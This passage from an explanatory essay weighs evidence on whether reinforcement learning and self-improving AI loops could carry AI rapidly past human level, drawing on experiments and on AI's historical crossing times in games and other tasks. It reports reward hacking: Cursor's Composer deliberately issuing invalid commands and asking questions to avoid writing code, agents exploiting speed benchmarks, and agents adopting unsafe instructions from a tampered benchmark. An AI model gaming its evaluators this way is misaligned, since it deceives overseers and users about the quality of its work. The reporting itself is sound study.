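A higher score could mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now solves more reliably the problems it could already solve sometimes. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

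$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose an untrained model has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while a trained model always solves half the problems and never solves the others. The trained model does better with one attempt per problem, solving 50% of them compared with 2% for the untrained model, but with 256 attempts the untrained model solves 99% and the trained model still solves 50%.

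Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and problems with images. With 128 attempts per question on one maths and science set, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more questions before reinforcement learning than after it. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because the researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 problems it rarely got right and found at least one sound solution for 24. They concluded that reinforcement learning made existing solutions more likely and made the model lose a few others. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, added new ones.

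More recent evidence shows that the useful change can be small. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a small model whose score on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. They had the untrained model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice of next word wherever it differed from the untrained model's. This affected only about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the untrained model start with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain.

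One reply is that reliability can amount to a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves the individual steps of a problem until the model can complete long solutions that it could not produce before. If a model gets each step of a 50-step task right 70% of the time, it will complete the task about once in 55 million attempts. If training raises that rate to 99%, it will complete the task 60% of the time. No practical test would have found the ability before training, though someone could say it was there all along.

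Reliability also matters because many tasks have no verifier. For example, 128 attempts at a tax return are of little use to an accountant who can't tell which one is right.

Other researchers tested whether models could combine old skills in new ways. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved problems with more numbers than they had practised with, including some whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems that join two questions, then tested them on problems that join three. A model with 4 billion weights scored 69% after this training, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

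But a model may need some practice at combining skills before reinforcement learning starts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had already practised chains of two problems learned to solve chains of up to five. Models that knew the separate skills but had never practised combining them didn't improve at all. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models could learn two mathematical skills well and still fail at problems that needed both. Their accuracy also stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

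Most of these findings make sense given how the scores work, since training can only reward things the model already does at least occasionally. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that developers can get around this by ordering problems from easy to hard. Practice at one level makes the model succeed occasionally at the next, which gives training something to reward. The original model's limits would then matter less at each level, as long as someone can keep supplying problems of the right difficulty.

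The dispute also matters less to the argument about human level than it first appears. Even if reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond what the original network could do in principle, that limit could be above human level. Language models now prove theorems that no person had proved, and the models in Yue and colleagues' experiments were small by comparison.

### How much failures teach

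Failures are useful in training, even though a wrong answer to a hard question usually contains little information, as the earlier calculation with ten possible answers showed. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained two models only by making their wrong solutions less likely. Both improved whether they had one attempt or 256, and they often matched models trained on both successes and failures. Rewarding only right solutions improved results with one attempt but worsened them with many, because the model's solutions became less varied.

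A model can learn from its errors because it already has other ideas. Suppose it gives three methods probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the first is wrong. If training cuts the first to 10%, the other two rise to 54% and 36%. Because of the model's existing knowledge, the remaining methods are much better than random guesses, even though the failure doesn't show which method is right. Learning this way works only if a good method is already among them.

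*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) found that plausible wrong answers had more effect in training than obviously wrong ones. At one stage of training, wrong examples also improved accuracy more per example than right ones.

*Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) found that training a model to imitate 19,000 solutions with wrong final answers raised its maths scores substantially, to only 5 to 10% below those of a model that imitated correct solutions. This is weak evidence of learning from errors, because a stronger model had written the solutions and many contained good reasoning before the mistake. The model being trained could improve by copying that reasoning.

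Models learn more from their failures when they are told what went wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), the model acts as its own teacher. Suppose its program crashes with a message saying that a date has the wrong format. If the model had seen that message while writing the program, it would have made different choices. Training adjusts the weights so that the model makes those choices without seeing the message. Each word gets its own correction, rather than a share of one score for the whole program.

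*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses written criticism in a similar way. The model makes an attempt, reads a critique and tries again, and training teaches it to produce the improved answer on the first attempt. Both methods turn a correction within one task into a lasting one. They partly address Patel's complaint that lessons disappear when the session ends, but developers still have to run the training.

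### Why learning after release is difficult

The main obstacle to continually training a model on its daily work is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what a network has already learned. A network with two weights shows why. Suppose its answer is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and both weights are 1, so it correctly answers 2 when both inputs are 1. We then train it to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Only $w_1$ affects this answer, so training raises it from 1 to 3. The network gets the new question right, but it now answers 4 to the old one.

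Weights of 3 and −1 would give the right answer to both questions, so the network has enough capacity. It forgot because the new example contained no information about the old question. Training on both examples together would solve the problem. Mixing old material into new training is a standard remedy called replay, but a company that adapts someone else's model often doesn't have the original data.

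*CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting gets worse in larger language models. Forgetting also depends on the training method. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved old skills much better than training on example answers did, even when both methods taught the new task equally well. The amount a model forgot depended on how far its behaviour on the new task had moved from where it started. Reinforcement learning tends to move it less because it strengthens answers the model already gives, which also makes it hard for the model to find new strategies.

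*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traced much of the forgetting in language models to words that rarely appear in the new training text. Whenever one word appears, training makes all the others slightly less likely in that position. Training only on tax law, for example, repeatedly lowers the probability of words used in recipes and never raises it. A small change to the training procedure removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven stable tests, without making the new material harder to learn. Repairing the weights afterwards did not produce the same benefit.

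Neural networks can also lose their ability to learn after long training. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) trained networks on a sequence of thousands of image-recognition tasks and found that they became much worse at learning new ones. The paper's proposed solution, continual backpropagation, prevented this decline in these experiments. It repeatedly resets a small, selected part of the network during ordinary training so that some fresh capacity is always available.

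Sutton, in Training Data's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method. He may be right, but the experiments with continual backpropagation are good evidence that it preserves a network's ability to learn, and much weaker evidence that it preserves what the network has already learned.

### Experiments with models that update themselves

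*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a system in which a model helps design its own training. Given a few examples of a coloured-grid puzzle, the model writes a "self-edit" that specifies practice data and training settings. SEAL trains a copy of the model accordingly and tests it on the puzzle. If the copy solves the puzzle, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write similar self-edits.

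The researchers tested SEAL on eight new puzzles with five self-edits each, and 29 of the 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to the right answer. Self-edits from a model without this reinforcement learning succeeded 8 times out of 40 (20%), and the success rate with no update at all was zero. The test was small, and the researchers had chosen puzzles they knew a small model could solve after suitable training.

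More importantly, each self-edit changed a separate copy, so the puzzle experiment didn't test whether the lessons could build up in one model. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) uses a setup closer to how a model would learn after release. It trains a model on twenty facts in sequence and checks whether it can still use the earlier facts after learning the later ones.

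Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) changes the network itself. Its experimental model, Hope, has several levels of memory that update at different rates, so some parts can adapt quickly while others preserve older knowledge. The researchers tested Hope on sequences of learning tasks and on finding information in long documents. These are sensible first tests, but doing well on them doesn't show that a model can get better at a job over several years.

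The alternative is to leave the weights alone and store lessons elsewhere. *DYNA* (2026) puts new facts in an external database that records how they relate to one another. The model can't suffer catastrophic forgetting, because its weights never change, but it still has to find the right fact. Su (2026), in *Intelligence + Continual Learning = Expertise*, argues that AI agents will need both kinds of learning and that nobody yet knows how best to combine them. Su runs a company that works on this problem, but it is plausible that agents will need both, since rules are easier to write down as notes than judgement is.

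Continual learning already works well for some narrower systems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of data from the engineering company Bosch to predict when machines would need maintenance. The factory introduced new products over time, for a total of 25 configurations, and the system had to learn each one without getting worse at the others. Continual-learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary retraining on new data. However, the system does only one kind of work, and its predictions can eventually be checked against what happens to the machines.

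### Products that learn from their users

Cursor, the coding company that Javed cited, updates the weights of its released models from everyday use. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer can accept or ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

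$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model does best by making a suggestion only when the suggestion has more than a 25% chance of success. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and releasing an updated model and collecting data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor released a version trained this way in September 2025. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported that it made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28$ is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions would have barely changed for the same amount of programming. The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. This helps programmers who are tired of interruptions, but it doesn't show that the model had become better at programming.

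Cursor later extended the method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that can produce a new version every five hours. The company collects billions of words and word fragments from users' interactions with Composer, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights, and tests the result before releasing it. In one comparison, the new version's edits were 2.28% more likely than the previous version's to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

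Javed's objection to batch updates applies here, since the product is retrained periodically rather than after each mistake, and one user's correction has almost no effect. People also designed the rewards and keep changing them.

### When the verifier is missing or wrong

Nearly all of these successes come from tasks where results can be judged quickly and fairly clearly. *SARL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning's heavy dependence on objective answers and automatic verifiers as a bottleneck. When no clear answer exists, an AI model can replace the verifier, but training may then teach the model being trained to get high scores from the judge instead of doing the task well, a problem known as reward hacking. To limit this risk, DeepSeek used no AI judges in R1-Zero's training, and in a later model's final phase of reinforcement learning it used them for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

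A maths verifier normally checks only the final answer, so a solution with bad reasoning and a lucky result gets full marks. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether a model's answer changed when its written reasoning was cut short, and whether another model could work out the answer from that reasoning. It found that rewarding right answers did not ensure that the reasoning affected the answer or that anyone could check it. A model may therefore learn to give better answers without learning a method that would work on a different kind of problem.

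This happened when Cursor trained its coding model, Composer. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, so that the failures wouldn't count against it. After engineers fixed this, they found that the model could also avoid penalties for bad code by asking the user a question instead of writing any, and it began to edit less and less.

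The engineers caught the second problem because they were monitoring how often Composer edited code and because users usually responded within an hour. A customs assistant might similarly learn to choose tariff codes that are less likely to trigger an audit, rather than the correct ones. Its record would improve every month, and its employer might not discover the problem for years.

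## Controlled experiments: systems that improve themselves over many rounds

Because Cursor's engineers were watching Composer, they noticed that it was avoiding work. A system that improves itself over many rounds with nobody watching is a harder case, since each round builds on the last and a flaw in the scoring can affect every later version. Experiments on such systems are the most direct test of whether learning from errors keeps producing gains, as premise 2 says, and whether a system can get better at improving itself, as premise 4 requires. The important details of each experiment are what improved, what judged the improvement, how many rounds it ran, and whether later rounds gained as much as earlier ones.

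### Self-play in board games

The clearest success is in board games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a program of the same name that kept improving by playing against itself, using no human games. Its neural network suggests moves and predicts who will win. A search program uses the network to look ahead through many continuations, and usually finds better moves than the network suggested. Training then adjusts the network to predict both the moves the search chose and the eventual winner. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which produces better games to learn from.

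AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had trained for several months. Silver and colleagues report in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) that AlphaGo Zero surpassed it after 36 hours of training and beat it by 100 games to none after 72 hours. By then AlphaGo Zero had played 4.9 million games against itself, according to the magazine *Discover*, or about 19 per second.

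Progress then slowed. Go programs have Elo ratings, in which a lead of $d$ points gives the weaker player a chance of winning of

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and reached AlphaGo Lee's Elo rating of 3,739 in a day and a half. A larger version reached 5,185 after 40 days of training, so the next 1,446 points took more than five weeks. The gain in strength was still large. By the Elo formula, AlphaGo Lee would win only about one in 4,100 games against the 40-day version. That version also won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's top-ranked player.

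Later that year, Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). They applied almost the same method to three games and trained a separate network for each.

| Game | Earlier program | Training time to pass it | Match after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses |
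| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Elmo | Under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses, against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

These times depend on a lot of hardware. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate its games, and a single chip would need more than two years to generate what they produced in four hours. The 72 draws in chess also suggest that the game itself limits improvement. Many players believe perfect chess ends in a draw, and if so, no program can improve very far on one that already never loses.

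Self-play works so well because a game, unlike bookkeeping, provides both a suitable opponent and a perfect verifier. A program's copy is always exactly as strong as the program, so each wins about half the time and every result carries nearly 1 bit of information. The program would get only about 0.01 bits per game from an opponent it beat once in a thousand games. The rules also determine the score, so it is as reliable in the millionth game as in the first.

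In these experiments, the player improved while the learning method, which people had designed, stayed the same from the first game to the last. Training made AlphaZero far better at chess but did not improve its ability to design systems that learn chess.

### Models that write their own exercises

Language models can practise in a similar way if they set their own problems. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues' *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model writes a short Python program and an input for it, and software runs the program to find the output. The model then has to work out the output from the program and input, a suitable input from the program and output, or the program from examples of its inputs and outputs. The software checks the model's answer.

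The model also earns a reward for setting good problems. If it solves a problem in a share $s$ of its attempts, the reward for having written that problem is

$$r_{\text{set}} = \begin{cases} 1-s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \end{cases}$$

A problem gets a reward of 0.75 if the model solves it in two of eight attempts, and zero if the model always or never solves it. The problems therefore get harder as the model improves, as the evenly matched opponent does in Go.

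When Zhao and colleagues had a programming model with 7 billion weights practise only on programs, its average score on six maths tests rose from 23.9% to 39.1%. Larger models gained more across maths and programming together: 5.7 points with 3 billion weights, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. On tasks like the ones they practised, the smallest model seemed to level off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps.

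This result supports premise 2, since the more capable models gained more from the same loop. But it comes from three sizes of one family of models. As in other reinforcement learning experiments, some of the gain in maths may also come from the models learning to use existing knowledge more reliably.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) went further and removed the outside check. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes questions, and another, the Solver, answers each one several times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. Maths scores rose by 6.49 points over three rounds. However, *Literature Review*, a summary of this work, reports that the gains tend to collapse after several rounds because the answers used for training get worse.

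The arithmetic of voting shows why this might happen. Suppose the Solver tries a question nine times and there is only one tempting wrong answer. If each attempt has a 90% chance of being right, the majority is right 99.9% of the time. This falls to 73% if the chance is 60%, and to 27% if it is 40%. The Challenger is rewarded most for questions that leave the Solver uncertain, which are the questions where the vote is least reliable. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) tries to stabilise the same loop by giving the Challenger a few human examples and training the Solver only on problems of medium difficulty.

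### Agents that rewrite their own code

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the program code that manages the model's tools, instructions and memory. Most experiments on self-rewriting agents change only the harness, because it is much quicker to change than the model's weights.

The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests:

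1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have produced few successors.
2. That agent reads the records of its own test runs and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It edits its own code to add the feature.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in public software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The discovered features included better editing tools and ways to handle long sessions.

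Zhang and colleagues also tested two weaker versions of the system. In the first, the original agent made every modification, so improved agents never made any. This version did worse than the full system, which is evidence that the later agents were better at making improvements as well as at fixing software. In the second, each agent built only on the most recent one. This version also did worse, because a mediocre agent sometimes contains an idea that leads to better agents several generations later.

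That last finding makes it hard to decide which agent to develop next. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that scores an agent by how well its descendants perform. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a task.

A more recent experiment is closer to premise 4, because the agent's job is AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², in which an outer agent repeatedly rewrites the code of an inner one. The inner agent then tries to improve programs for tasks such as training a model. Each version gets the same budget in dollars, so none can score higher by spending more. In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The inner agent's grade rose from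 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

Seven successes sound like steady progress, but luck alone would produce several. Grades vary by chance, and the system keeps any version that sets a new record. If all 100 versions were equally good, the $n$th would still have a $1/n$ chance of scoring higher than every earlier one, so the expected number of "improvements" after the first version would be

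$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\cdots+\frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2$$

The true figure would be slightly lower, since some rewrites didn't run at all. Two repeat runs kept two and four rewrites.

Tests on tasks that weren't used to choose the winners are much better evidence. The final agent matched or beat the human-designed one on all four of these benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any task used to choose it, so the improvement was real. Most of it may have come early, though, because the version from step 47 beat the final one on two of the four.

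The changes were sensible engineering. The original agent reread its whole history of attempts at every step, while the final agent read a short summary, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. The final agent also kept several approaches going instead of always refining the current best one. One new rule, meant to guard against lucky scores, never changed a decision.

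### Searching for better algorithms and training recipes

AI can also look for improvements to the algorithms that AI runs on. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program and a fixed automatic test to score them. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one computation in the training of Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%.

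AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini models, so this is a self-improvement loop, but a weak one. A 23% increase in speed cuts the time a computation takes by about 19%. Since that reduced total training time by only 1%, the computation must have taken up about 5% of training, which limits how much more time speeding it up further could save. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a 1% saving equals about three days of progress at that rate.

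In 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a much simpler loop. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training, and keeps the edit if the model then predicts unseen text better. Each trial takes little compute because the model is small, but edits that help small models may not help large ones, as the earlier estimates of algorithmic progress suggested.

People and AI agents now compete on a similar task, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. An April 2026 study in *Notes*, a series of short research updates from the AI evaluation organisation METR, sorted the contest's improvements by whether people or agents had contributed them. Contests like this are useful because anyone can verify the result and see who found what. But an agent that sets a new record has improved a training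 recipe, and this leads to a better agent only if someone uses the recipe to train its successor.

### Why the gains run out

Outside games, most self-improvement loops level off quickly. In their review of such systems, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues found that models that revise their own work typically stop improving after a few rounds, and that even the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on external tests.

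A system that relies on its own judgement can remove only the errors it can recognise. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gets 60 right, makes 20 mistakes that it can spot on a second look, and 20 that it can't. It throws out the 20 it spots and trains on the other 80 answers, of which 75% are right. If training raises its accuracy to 75%, all its remaining mistakes are ones it can't spot, so it stops improving after one round. AlphaGo Zero avoided this because the rules of Go determined the winner of every game, which gave it new information to learn from.

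This limit seems to have shaped the whole field. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counted 55 self-improvement loops across 22 subject areas. In 53 of them, the system could check its work by running a test or simulation or by reproducing a reported result. Researchers added 33 of the loops in August 2026, and all 33 relied on tests or simulations. Economics, clinical decisions, law, history and philosophy had almost no loops, because the practical work in these subjects has no automatic check. Models still scored between 68% and 81% on factual knowledge of these subjects, about as well as in subjects where loops exist.

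Among the 17 subjects with suitable data, those that were harder to check had far fewer loops, even after controlling for model capability (a correlation of −0.67). After controlling for difficulty of checking, capability was more weakly related to the number of loops, and that relationship could be due to chance. However, the census counts only loops that researchers have built, and they may have started with the easiest ones.

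An outside test can also mislead. METR reported in March 2026 that the people who maintain the software in SWE-bench would reject roughly half of the solutions from recent agents that pass the benchmark's tests. A loop that selects for passing tests could therefore keep raising its score while producing more code that maintainers would reject.

Srikanth and colleagues measured this kind of failure directly. They asked their agents to speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips, then checked whether the gains remained when the code ran inside a real training program. The original agent exploited the isolated speed test in 55% of cases, the final agent in 32%, and the human-designed agent in 39%. The drop from the original to the final agent is encouraging because the loop had never selected for honesty on this task. One likely reason for it is that the system chose between agents using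 scores the agents couldn't see. But 32% is still high for a process that builds on its own results. *What Improves, Who Drives It* describes an experiment in which a tampered benchmark led self-modifying agents to adopt unsafe instructions, which stayed in later versions even after the experimenters switched to a clean benchmark.

Even with a perfect test, the easy gains usually go first. Cunningham and Shetty's 2026 "apple-picking" model compares research to an orchard where the low fruit goes quickly and the rest takes more effort to reach. For a rough illustration, suppose a system can reach a total gain $G$ and each round finds a share $f$ of whatever is left. Round $n$ then adds

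$$g_n = fG(1-f)^{n-1}$$

With $G = 50$ points and $f = 0.4$, the first four rounds add 20, 12, 7.2 and 4.3 points. A better improver could raise $f$, but that would only produce the same 50 points sooner. To gain more than 50 points, it has to raise $G$ by finding kinds of improvement that were previously out of reach.

The NanoGPT contest shows the pattern among human researchers. Contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to just under three in January 2025, halving it about every two months. At that rate the record would have been about 20 seconds by July, but it was still over two minutes. Progress has continued over a longer period, but more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

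Model collapse, a different problem, affects systems that train on their own unfiltered output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that successive generations of such models lose variety. Suppose a fact appears in one text in a thousand, and each new model trains on a thousand texts written by the last. There is a 37% chance that none of those texts contains the fact, and once one generation loses it, later generations can't recover it.

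Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied later that year that collapse happens because each generation discards the data before it. A simple case shows how much this matters. Let each model estimate an average from $n$ examples, and let $v$ be the mean squared error that this adds in one generation. If every generation trains only on the previous model's output, the errors accumulate, and after $k$ generations the total is $kv$. If each generation also keeps the original data and everything since, new examples count for less and less, and the total is

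$$v\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\cdots+\frac{1}{k^2}\right) < 1.65\,v$$

After 100 generations, the error is $100v$ in the first case and about $1.6v$ in the second. Zhang and colleagues cite a less optimistic result by Dohmatob and others, in which even a small share of machine-written data stopped larger training sets from helping. Developers can reduce the risk of collapse by keeping human data and filtering the rest, so it is unlikely to stop a careful company. But keeping old data only prevents decline, and improvement still requires some way to tell good output from bad.

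### Improving at a task and improving at improving

All these systems got better at something. Fewer of them changed the process that made them better:

| System | What changed | What judged it | Length of run | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Network weights | Rules of Go | 40 days | Learning method |
| Absolute Zero | Weights and practice problems | Python | Over 200 training steps | Learning method |
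| R-Zero | Weights and practice problems | The model's own majority vote | 3 rounds | Learning method |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's code | Programming tests | 80 rounds | Model weights and the rule for choosing parents |
| AIDE² | Inner agent's code | Scores hidden from the inner agent | 99 rewrites | Model weights and the outer agent |
| MetaRSI-v1 | Data, code, weights and the plan for changing them | Questions and programs with checkable answers | 5 rounds | Final evaluation |

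A stronger agent isn't necessarily a better improver. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, published in November 2026, notes that the Huxley-Gödel Machine experiments found an agent's current score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. The fair way to test a new improver is to start two runs from the same system with the same resources, using the old improver in one and the new improver in the other. The paper reviews the few comparisons of this kind.

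Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They took the agent from step 47 of their run and had it rewrite its own code as the outer agent. In other runs, the human-designed agent did the rewriting from the same starting point. After three runs of 50 steps each, the average grades were 0.780 for the AI-designed improver and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The AI-designed improver did no obvious harm, and it got close to its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40. That might mean it is faster, but three runs are too few to tell, and more would have cost too much.

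Tan and colleagues got a clearer result with MetaRSI-v1, which can change a model's training data, its harness and its weights. After each round, it can also revise how it chooses and plans those changes. They compared it with a version that kept its original plan:

| | Gain in second round | Gain in last round | Total gain after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 4.9 points | 0.7 points | 20.7 points |
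| Revised plan | 7.2 points | 1.4 points | 26.2 points |

Revising the plan helped, so this system got better at improving itself. The comparison somewhat favors the revised plan, because it counts the resources used for revisions separately. More importantly, the gains shrank with both plans. From the second round to the fifth, each round's gain averaged 52% of the previous round's with the original plan and 58% with the revised one. If those rates continued forever, all further rounds together would add less than 1 point with the original plan and about 2 with the revised one. Gains would grow only if the rate were above 100%.

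Benchmark scores have a maximum, which makes gains look smaller as a system approaches it, so gains in the underlying ability may have slowed less than gains in the scores. Still, nothing in the comparison suggests acceleration. *What Improves, Who Drives It* concludes that revised improvers have shown an advantage in particular settings over a few generations, but that nobody has yet shown such advantages compounding indefinitely.

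AIDE² completed a round about every two hours, but if each round gains less than the last, faster rounds only bring the system to its limit sooner. A stronger model might raise that limit by making new kinds of improvement possible. None of these experiments let a system train its successor from scratch, so they can't show how large that effect would be. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the Darwin Gödel Machine could eventually rewrite the code that trains its own model, but left this for later work because training a model takes so much computing power.

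## The historical record: how long AI has stayed within the human range

AI has gone from beginner to world class at several tasks, so we can check the argument's conclusion against history. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technology to help forecast AI, did much of this work around 2020. For each task, its researchers looked for the year when a program first matched a beginner or ordinary person and the year when one first matched or passed the best humans.

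| Task | Start | End | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program plays at beginner level | 2006: a program's rating passes the highest human rating | 49 years |
| English draughts (checkers) | About 1956: a program can beat novices | 1994: a program draws six games with the world champion | About 38 years |
| Go | Before 1987: programs are better than beginners | 2017: AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player | Over 30 years |
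| StarCraft | 1998: programs can beat a new player | 2018: AlphaStar beats a strong professional | About 20 years |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | 1996: a program is slightly worse than specialists | 2016: a program is about as good as eight specialists | 20 years |
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | 2012: a program beats untrained volunteers | 2015: a program beats a trained person | 3 years |

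Most of these crossings took decades. Before several of them were complete, Grace (2015) used chess, Go and similar games to argue in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* that general AI would also take some time to get from the least demanding paid work to AI research. If AI crosses the human range slowly in each of many skills, and at different times, it probably won't cross it quickly in all of them combined.

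### How the endpoints change the answer

The durations are less exact than they look. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its starting date from a chart that puts a 1957 program at an Elo rating of about 800, but the chart gives no source. The end date is 2006 because the program Rybka then had a rating of 2902, against 2851 for Garry Kasparov. One match is weak evidence of which player is stronger overall, but many people would choose 1997 as the end date because the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match that year, which would make the crossing 40 years.

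The draughts date has a similar problem. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* dates the end of the crossing to the 1994 match between the program Chinook and the champion Marion Tinsley. Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer after six draws, and Chinook never beat him in a match. For Go, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) establishes only that programs had passed beginners by 1987, because early programs seldom played in human tournaments and so had no ratings.

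In StarCraft, the top of the human range is higher than the table suggests. The professional who lost 5–0 to AlphaStar had finished about 13th in that year's world circuit, according to *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020). A year later, Fortune (2019) reported that AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players, so a few people were still better. Many observers also thought AlphaStar had won the earlier matches by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any person could, and Korzekwa (2019) mostly agrees in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*.

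In detecting diabetic retinopathy, AI started near the top of the human range. Specialists correctly identified about 82% of diseased eyes and 95% of healthy ones. The 1996 program managed 88.4% and 83.5%, so it missed less disease but raised more false alarms. Google's 2016 program reached 97.5% and 93.4%. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* describes this as about ten years of progress, although the two programs are twenty years apart. Either way, AI that starts just below the experts can stay there for ten years or more.

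The three-year crossing in image recognition has the weakest human comparison. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used five volunteers to represent ordinary people. They labelled between 74% and 89% of the photographs correctly, with a median of 81%. The top of the range was 94.9%, scored by the better of two people who had studied the categories. The 2012 program scored 84.7%, which beats the median volunteer but not the best one, so measuring from the best volunteer would make the crossing even shorter. Nobody knows how well a person could do after years of practice, because people don't compete at labelling photographs. AIhub (2024) reported that people still outperformed these models in real-world applications, even though the models had passed them on the test.

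The time AI has spent in the human range also depends on whether we time a whole field or one program. Researchers needed over 30 years to take Go programs through the human range, but AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to beyond AlphaGo Lee in 36 hours. Researchers spent most of the 30 years finding a method that worked. For a task like accounting, the 30-year figure is the better guide if an AI needs a new method to pass human level, and the 36-hour figure is better if it needs only more practice with a method it already has.

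### How wide is the range of underlying ability?

A commenter on Grace's 2015 essay raised what seems to me the best objection to using chess. A grandmaster differs from a beginner mainly in training. If everyone had the same training, the range of human skill would be much narrower, and Bostrom's claim about the village idiot and Ed Witten concerns that narrower range. Competitive games may also be a biased sample, because a game in which practice hardly helped would attract few serious players.

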